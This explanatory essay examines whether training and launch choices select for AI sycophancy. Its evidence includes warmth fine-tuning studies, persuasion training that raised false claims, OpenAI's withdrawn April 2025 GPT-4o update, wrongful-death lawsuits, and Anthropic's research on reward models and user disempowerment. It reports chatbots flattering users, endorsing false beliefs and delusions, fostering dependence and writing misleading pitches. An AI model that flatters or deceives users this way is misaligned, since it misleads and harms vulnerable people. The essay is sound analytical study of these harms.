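The warmth experiment used no feedback from users during training. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its content. They then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten replies. This kind of training, called *supervised fine-tuning*, raises the probability that the model assigns to the example text. Nobody rates the model's own replies, so the training doesn't reward replies for pleasing people.

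The five models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to GPT-4o. To measure warmth, the researchers used a small language model to estimate how much more natural a reply seemed after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". People who rated a sample also found the trained models warmer.

Ibrahim and colleagues next gave the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase on these plain questions was 7.43 points, a relative increase of about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

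The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, her attitude to the chatbot, or what she thought the answer was.

| What the question included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

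In the paper's example, a user says she has been feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one offers sympathy and then agrees. Some of the errors in the false-belief rows would have occurred anyway, because warm models also do worse on plain questions. The paper separately estimates this baseline gap at 6.8 points, so stating a false belief added roughly four points.

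The warm models gave sad users worse answers, but no sad user had rewarded a wrong answer, because the training had no users in it. An effect that is worse for vulnerable people is therefore weaker evidence that the model was selected to target them than it first appears. In Williams's experiment, the favourite-colour run linked the difference in how users were treated to the ratings. The warm models probably did worse with sad users because people often soften the truth for someone who is upset, and a model trained on human writing learns to associate comfort with agreement.

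### What the cold models rule out

The errors are a by-product of warmth only if warmth caused them. Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter and might have left out useful detail, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

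The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the question. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. So neither the choice of conversations nor fine-tuning itself can explain most of the warm models' additional errors.

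The cold examples also help to rule out the possibility that the warm models were only imitating mistakes that GPT-4o may have introduced when it made the replies warmer. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o produced the cold examples by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most factual mistakes from the first rewriting should have survived into the cold set. The cold models did not become less accurate overall, so copied mistakes are unlikely to be the main cause of the warm models' lower accuracy. The control is slightly weaker for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate, so each example changed the model less.

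The controls don't show which part of the warm style made the models less accurate. For the warm rewriting, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to reassure users and validate their feelings as well as to sound informal and friendly. For the cold rewriting, they instructed it to remove all of this. A model trained to validate feelings might generalise to endorsing false beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets may differ in more than warmth. One could test this by training a third set of models on replies that are equally friendly but correct the user when she is wrong. If those models stayed accurate, the cause would be validation rather than friendliness.

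Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three of the models to be warm, without further training. Errors rose again, though less consistently, and by as much as 14 points in one model when the user stated a false belief. No new selection could have produced these errors, so the models must already have associated warm replies with less accurate ones.

That association may have come from human writing, as suggested above. It may also have come from earlier training, if the people who compared replies preferred warm answers to correct ones (discussed in the section on Claude's reward model). In that case, the earlier training selected for agreement, and asking for warmth brought it out. The experiment is good evidence that the errors were a by-product of the warmth training, but it can't rule out that an earlier process selected for them.

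A company could also end up selecting for this by-product if people used a warm version more because it agreed with them, and the company launched it because of that higher use. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, discussed in the next section, raises the question of whether this happened with a real product.

### Messages that win over an audience

A third experiment is harder to classify. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In one version of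 the training, they also taught it to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages, and models trained this way generally won more often. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the version that also learned from the audience's thoughts. The second column shows how far above 50% each model scored when compared with its untrained version. A score of 50% would mean that it did no better than before training.

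| Model and task | Gain in wins (points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which can make small changes sound large. Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches was from about 23 pitches to 27. Their abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, although the two figures come from different training methods. The increase for Qwen on social media is much larger, from about 17 posts with false claims to 49. Populist language also became more common in both models' campaign statements.

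Training may have selected for the harmful content, although El and Zou call it a by-product because nobody asked for it. If shoppers chose a pitch because they believed a false claim in it, training selected for that belief, just as the booking chatbot's training selected for the belief that a ticket was on its way. The audience saw the messages but not the original product descriptions or articles, so it could reward an appealing false claim without being able to tell that it was false.

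The evidence is mixed. False claims and success rose together in most cases, as they would if the claims helped to win votes. But after training, Llama's posts won more often but contained fewer false claims, and Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less truthful with almost no gain in sales. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts, populism and misleading sales pitches increased again. False claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

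A test with real people confirmed only part of the result. People who saw pairs of Llama's sales texts preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is good evidence that training made the texts more appealing to people as well as to simulated shoppers. But the test didn't compare honest texts with misleading ones, so the misleading claims may not have contributed to the preference.

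The paper's examples suggest that the answer may vary from claim to claim. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. A shopper might well choose the case for that reason. In another example, a post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 when the article said at least 78. Two extra deaths seem unlikely to win an audience. The untrained model had given no figures, so perhaps training favoured specific details. The error would then be a by-product of including more details, since each one is another chance to get something wrong.

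The editing test from the first section would separate these cases. One could delete the word "silicone" or correct the number of deaths, then ask the same audience to choose again.

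## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT used by default. ChatGPT began to praise people's ideas and agree with them so readily that many users complained, and three days later OpenAI started to withdraw the new version. The company had trained it partly on users' ratings and then launched it partly because users in an A/B test liked it. Either step could have selected for flattery, and evidence about one step doesn't show whether the other did.

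### A new reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, several reward signals score the model's replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI weights each signal, and the weights shape how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

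In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which people often give before they know whether a reply has helped them.

An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless separately could together cause flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.10 lower than a plain one, while user approval scores it 0.20 higher. Suppose also that two training changes each add user approval to the total score with a weight of 0.3.

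| Changes included | Flattering reply's score minus plain reply's score |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.10 |
| Either one alone | −0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = −0.04 |
| Both | −0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = +0.02 |

Training discourages flattery when either change is made alone but encourages it when both are made. OpenAI reports that each of its real changes had looked beneficial individually, which fits this pattern. But its launch process did not then include a test for sycophancy, so one change alone could have increased flattery without anyone measuring it.

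### How HH won the A/B test

Before launch, OpenAI ran the new version on standard tests, had its own experts talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The standard test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

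In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how the company chose the update. Engineers had made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that one of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

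By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track use. He said this was controversial among colleagues who had previously cared more about impressive demonstrations than about how many people used them.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, objected to HH. One member said the team found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a somewhat different account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and the expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, some staff had doubts, but OpenAI gave more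 weight to the figures from users.

The launch decision was a separate selection step from training, and OpenAI might have chosen HH for reasons unrelated to its flattery. People might return more often to a chatbot that remembers their projects or knows about recent events. If that was why OpenAI chose HH, the launch decision selected for memory or fresher knowledge, and flattery reached everyone as a by-product, even if the ratings had selected for it during training. Flattery could also have emerged from training by accident and then been selected for at launch because it brought people back.

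The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, claims that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT "specifically to boost interaction rates". The employees' statements support the narrower claim that the company tried several recipes and chose one that did well on return rates and preferences. If flattery contributed to that result, it was selected for, whether or not anybody wanted a flattering chatbot.

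Even then, it would not follow that OpenAI selected for dependence. Dependent users come back daily, so dependence could raise the return rate. But dependence may take months to develop, and neither OpenAI nor the Times gives the length of the A/B test. If the test was short, HH probably won before many users could have become dependent on it.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and says this quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about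 24 hours.

Users had liked this version in a test, but the public hated it. The people who complained may not have been typical, or a compliment that pleases someone once may annoy her by the tenth time. Being called a genius may also mean less to her once she sees that ChatGPT has told many other people the same thing. OpenAI gives no usage figures for those days, so we can't tell from the complaints whether people used ChatGPT less.

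Replacing HH with the earlier version reduced the flattery, which is good evidence that something in the update had increased it. The users, the app and its price were much the same from one week to the next, so a pure deployment effect is unlikely. But the replacement removed the whole update at once, including the new reward signal, the changes to memory and the fresher data, so it can't show which part was responsible.

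The change to the system prompt came closer to an experiment on flattery itself, because the model stayed the same. If OpenAI had given the new instructions to a random half of users for a few weeks, it could have compared how often each half returned. A lower return rate with the new instructions would have suggested that flattery was bringing people back, provided the instructions didn't also make replies shorter or less useful. Instead, OpenAI was trying to fix a fault quickly and changed the prompt for everybody, then replaced the model the next day.

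### The missing ablation

To find which change was responsible, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with some of the changes left out and measure sycophancy each time. Three changes make eight combinations, including all of them and none. Testing only the removal of one change at a time could give a misleading answer. In the numerical example above, removing either change stops the flattery, so two teams that each removed a different one could both conclude that they had found the cause.

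OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several teams then examined HH's ingredients and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The reporters don't describe how the teams established this, and neither the Times investigation nor OpenAI's two posts report an ablation. The company may have run one internally, but the public evidence for its diagnosis is its own judgement.

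That judgement is plausible because Williams and colleagues had already shown with simulated users that training on ratings can select for pleasing but harmful replies. Their experiment gives reason to suspect the new reward signal, but it doesn't show how much that signal contributed to HH.

### Flattery before the update

The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In March, he and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed the chatbot understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The signal added in April can't explain GG's sycophancy or these emails, because both came before it.

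OpenAI kept GG because returning to a still earlier version would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Keeping GG's flattery was therefore a side effect of that decision, though earlier training may still have selected for the flattery.

A likely source is another kind of user feedback. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) traced GPT-4o's popularity to comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. A user saw two replies side by side and picked one, and OpenAI trained the model on those choices. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

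Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Schechner and colleagues report both results, citing people who worked on the model. If these accounts are right, the training made replies more appealing without making the model much better at science or reasoning. Flattery may have been part of the appeal, but so may a friendlier tone or a neater layout, and it would take an editing test to tell them apart.

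One person who worked on the model described the resulting rise in daily users as a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued to use them in later updates. The Journal doesn't report the size of the rise or how OpenAI separated the effect of training from ChatGPT's general growth. Its account suggests that the two selection steps reinforced each other. Training on preferences produced versions that people used more, and the company then continued that training because use had risen.

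### OpenAI's case for counting return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it doesn't try to hold people's attention, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It does track how often people come back, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

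This position has some merit. A chatbot that makes a simple task take longer increases session length, but people might well give up on it and not return. However, people may return every day without benefiting if they are dependent on ChatGPT or if, unlike the users in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, they overestimate what a visit is worth.

Suppose 1,000 people try each of two versions, and 550 return to the new one the next day, compared with 500 for the old one. The return rate would be the same whether the extra 50 found the new version useful, enjoyed being told they were right, or felt unable to stay away. OpenAI could learn more by asking a random sample of returning users whether they had finished what they came to do, and whether they wished they used ChatGPT less.

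After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let personality problems block a release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI can use such tests to select against flattery when it chooses between versions, but only against the kinds of flattery the tests detect. Williams and colleagues found that general tests missed harmful replies that a model gave only to a small group of users.

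The incentive to please users remained. Four employees told the Times that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to Schechner and colleagues, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and safety testing.

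### Measuring attachment and training against it

By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a reason to look for a cause, but there is no comparison group, and among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis with any chatbot or with none. OpenAI and others argue that it is still unclear how much AI contributes to such crises, while some doctors think a chatbot that agrees with everything can trigger or worsen delusions.

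After OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025, its safety staff analysed a sample of conversations. They estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The Times gives no equivalent figures for GPT-4o, so we can't tell from these estimates whether training raised or lowered the number of people who may be at risk.

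In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better and calm such conversations down. According to Schechner and colleagues, the company said the changes reduced the rate of replies that didn't fully follow its mental health guidelines by 65%. Training of this kind selects against certain replies, but it may not reduce dependence, because a chatbot's constant availability can make a user dependent on it even if it follows every guideline.

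Later comparisons suggest that much of the flattery depended on the model. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. ChatGPT didn't become harder to access, so availability alone can't explain the earlier behaviour. But the models differ in many ways, and these results cover only what chatbots write in tests, so they don't show how users' lives were affected.

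The MIT laboratory that had studied ChatGPT's users with OpenAI (a later section covers that work) found GPT-5 much improved in simulated mental health crises. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the model still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When the less agreeable GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained of its colder tone, and some described losing a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. By mid-October he believed OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could choose a friendlier personality for GPT-5.

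OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and users protested again, many using the hashtag #Keep4o. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day. Fortune calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The Times had reported hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number several times larger. The protesters said they didn't feel the same rapport with GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One of them wrote, about being told "I love you", that "only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

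These users could still talk to a chatbot in the same app at any hour, so constant availability can't fully explain their distress. Familiarity with GPT-4o may explain part of it, since people often object when a company replaces a product they know well, but the complaints about coldness suggest that the model's manner also mattered. Some users may have been dependent on GPT-4o in the sense defined here, because losing it distressed them.

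The protests are weaker evidence about how common such attachment was, because anyone still choosing GPT-4o six months after its replacement was probably more attached to it than the average user had ever been. The protests also can't show that OpenAI selected for attachment. Training could have selected for warm replies because people rated them highly, with attachment developing over the following months as a by-product. But the reaction gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep its chatbots warm. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 because attached users demanded it, the company let attachment affect which models survived. In that narrow sense, the decision selected for attachment, whatever had caused the attachment.

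### What the lawsuits disclosed

Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, filed the first widely reported suit over GPT-4o. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes a complaint that draws on Adam's chat logs and OpenAI's moderation data. By the Raines' account, the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with the weekly count rising from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. By March, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and its memory feature had recorded that he called it his "primary lifeline".

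If these figures are accurate, they are strong evidence that OpenAI's software detected signs of danger while he was using ChatGPT more and more, which bears on whether the company should have acted. They also show that the increase began months before HH, so the April update can't have started it. They don't show whether his growing dependence improved any score that OpenAI used.

The same is true of a suit that Kristie Carrier filed in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that, according to the complaint, Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025. That period begins before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Other complaints allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch GPT-4o a day before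 a Google announcement. Haste could explain why a company missed a harmful behaviour, but not why training had produced it.

In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 of the suits and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). At least 18 related suits were in that proceeding by June, when Florida became the first state to sue. Eight more states sued on 14 October. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states also treat sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to raise engagement and build dependency.

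Arizona's attorney general went further, alleging that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT "to maximize compulsive use among minors" (the press release appears in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026)). Sycophancy alone can't establish that, because a company that trained on thumbs-up ratings could produce a sycophantic chatbot without measuring compulsive use. No court has established the states' allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

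More chat logs may soon become public. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to seal conversations between ChatGPT and Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the judge allowed OpenAI to withhold one name and any practical instructions for making weapons. Such logs can show how ChatGPT responded to someone in distress, but they contain no reward weights or A/B test results.

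In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that could produce more useful records. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) lists user engagement, retention and sycophancy among the subpoena's subjects. The most informative records would be the results for each version that OpenAI tested against HH, including its sycophancy and its return rate. If more sycophantic versions had higher return rates than less sycophantic ones with the same memory and knowledge, that would be good evidence that choosing a version by its return rate selected for flattery.

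## Claude's user ratings and its reward model

Researchers at Anthropic have examined the training signal directly. A reward model can score any reply, so they can give it a flattering reply and a plain one to the same message and check which scores higher. This doesn't require training a chatbot first or waiting to see how users behave.

### Which replies people preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found all of them sycophantic. The chatbots praised writing more when the user said she liked it, and they often gave up correct answers when she asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the researchers asked whether that feedback favoured sycophancy.

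They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a data set that Anthropic uses to train reward models. A person had already marked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the two replies on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used these comparisons to predict the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

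Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature than reply B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability, with a sum of 0 giving 50%. If two replies differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.24, people prefer the reply with more of it about 56% of the time. The strongest features had roughly this effect.

The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs held back for testing, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of what people preferred, though not always the best. People also tended to prefer truthful replies. Because the formula holds the other 22 features fixed, it provides better evidence than a count of how often agreeable replies won. This still isn't an editing test, and a feature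 that GPT-4 didn't assess could explain part of the result.

### What the Claude 2 reward model picked

Anthropic had used some of this data to train the reward model for Claude 2. To see what that model rewarded, the researchers sampled 32 replies to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then used the reward model to select the best of N.

As N rose in the best-of-N test, the chosen replies conformed less to users' beliefs about the answer and repeated users' mistakes less often. But repeated mistakes and biased feedback on users' writing both became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Both procedures used the same reward model, though with different starting models and prompts. A best-of-N test can therefore show a behavior becoming less common when full training makes it more common.

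The researchers also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by starting each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful replies. This version consistently picked less sycophantic replies from the same candidates, so the ordinary reward model had been rejecting better ones. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed to it. But training with the ordinary reward model didn't remove it, whereas training with one that strongly penalised sycophancy should have.

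In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the reward model chose between a correction and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. It preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time, but this may have been because the correction had no explanation. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, although on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

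Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were crowd-workers who had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they probably didn't choose agreeing replies because they wanted to hear that they were right. They also couldn't look anything up, and it is more likely that the replies persuaded them. Training on such judgements would select for persuasive writing and could produce false agreement as a side effect.

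### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied broader effects on Claude's users. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals what somebody's values are. The researchers therefore measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects:

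- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot confirms a user's belief that her colleagues are secretly following her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user relies on the chatbot to decide whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the chatbot writes a message ending the relationship, and she sends it unchanged.

They also rated four conditions that might make these effects more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, treating it as an authority, and "reliance and dependency". The last is close to dependence as defined here. A moderate rating requires signs that the user has difficulty functioning without the chatbot or is distressed when it is unavailable, so heavy use alone doesn't qualify.

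The sample was about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as ordinary programming, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,000 as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus's ratings matched a person's exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. The table also includes a figure for action distortion from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

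| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for action distortion | 1 in 6,000 |
| Severe vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe reliance and dependency | 1 in 390 |
| Signs that reality distortion had occurred | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that action distortion had occurred | 1 in 5,600 |

The reliance figure comes from 3,850 conversations that the researchers grouped to study it. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first, and some worried about running out of messages. About a quarter had no working support from other people. If loneliness explains why they came to rely on Claude, their reliance would be a deployment effect, but the transcripts can't show whether it does. The researchers rated each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user's reliance had grown over time.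 The figures also count conversations rather than users, so one dependent user may account for many of them.

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In cases of reality distortion, the user most often asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did so, and the user built on it. Claude seldom invented something false.

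### More thumbs-up, except after regret

If users like conversations with disempowerment potential, their ratings could train a reward model to favour them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues therefore examined more than 560,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds. This pattern was consistent across subjects, so it wasn't merely a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

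The ratings were much lower when users had already acted and regretted it. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and later said "it wasn't me". Ratings were also low where users seemed to have adopted value judgements that weren't their own, though the researchers had no confirmed examples to check the classifier that flagged these conversations. But users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above the baseline, probably because they didn't know it was false.

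This fits OpenAI's explanation that people often rate a reply before they know whether it helped. But the researchers used expressions of regret to identify many of the harmful actions, so low ratings in those cases result partly from how they defined harmful actions.

A thumbs-up also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less directive reply. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found that many people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT complained about its flattery, while people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought affirmation. The high ratings may come largely from people who asked for the kind of reply they got.

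If Anthropic trained directly on these ratings, the training would encourage disempowering replies. The ratings alone don't show whether a reward model has learned to favour such replies.

### The rise during 2025

In the same rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the new models probably don't explain the whole increase. It continued over several months, whereas a change caused only by the new models should have appeared soon after their release.

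Software also made up a shrinking share of rated conversations, perhaps because Claude had become better at programming and gave users less to complain about. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 300 are complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates 200 of those complaints, the disempowering share rises from 2% to 2.5%, even though Claude treats vulnerable users the same as before.

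A shift in what users discussed can't explain the whole rise, because rates also went up within the subjects where disempowerment potential was most common. But the people discussing those subjects may have changed. Signs of vulnerability increased considerably, which could mean that more vulnerable people were using Claude, that they were more willing to rate it, or that users in general had become more comfortable confiding in it. People's standards for a good reply can also shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit training data for biases caused by changes in the raters' state.

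Sharma, McCain and colleagues also compared each subject's monthly popularity with how often its conversations were disempowering. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software. The mental health figure is consistent with disempowering replies attracting users but doesn't prove it, because any two quantities that rise over the same 14 months will be strongly correlated, whatever causes them to rise. The researchers say they can't attribute the increase to any single cause.

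To isolate the model's contribution, Anthropic could give the same saved user messages to Claude Sonnet 4 and its predecessor and compare the replies. If the newer model's replies were more disempowering, changes in the users couldn't be the reason. Anthropic would still have to find out whether training had selected for the difference.

### Letting a reward model choose

Sharma, McCain and colleagues next tested a reward model directly:

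1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply. In some, for example, the user asked Claude to decide something for her.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten replies to each, under instructions to validate users and tell them what to do. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that were most likely to produce disempowering replies.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, wrote 32 replies to each of the 360. Opus 4.5 graded each reply for whether it supported disempowerment.
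4. A reward model picked the best of N replies, and the researchers recorded how often its choice was a disempowering one.

They used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and two artificial ones. One artificial model picked a disempowering reply only when there was no alternative, and the other picked one whenever it could. When half of the replies are disempowering and N is 4, these models give the lowest and highest rates that selection could produce, about 6% and 94%. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would stay at 50%.

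Selection by the standard reward model neither raised nor lowered the rate substantially. Selection by the artificial models could change it, so a lack of variation among Sonnet's replies doesn't explain the flat result. This is good evidence that the standard model doesn't strongly select for disempowerment overall on these prompts. It also means the model would do little to remove disempowering replies if another part of training had produced them.

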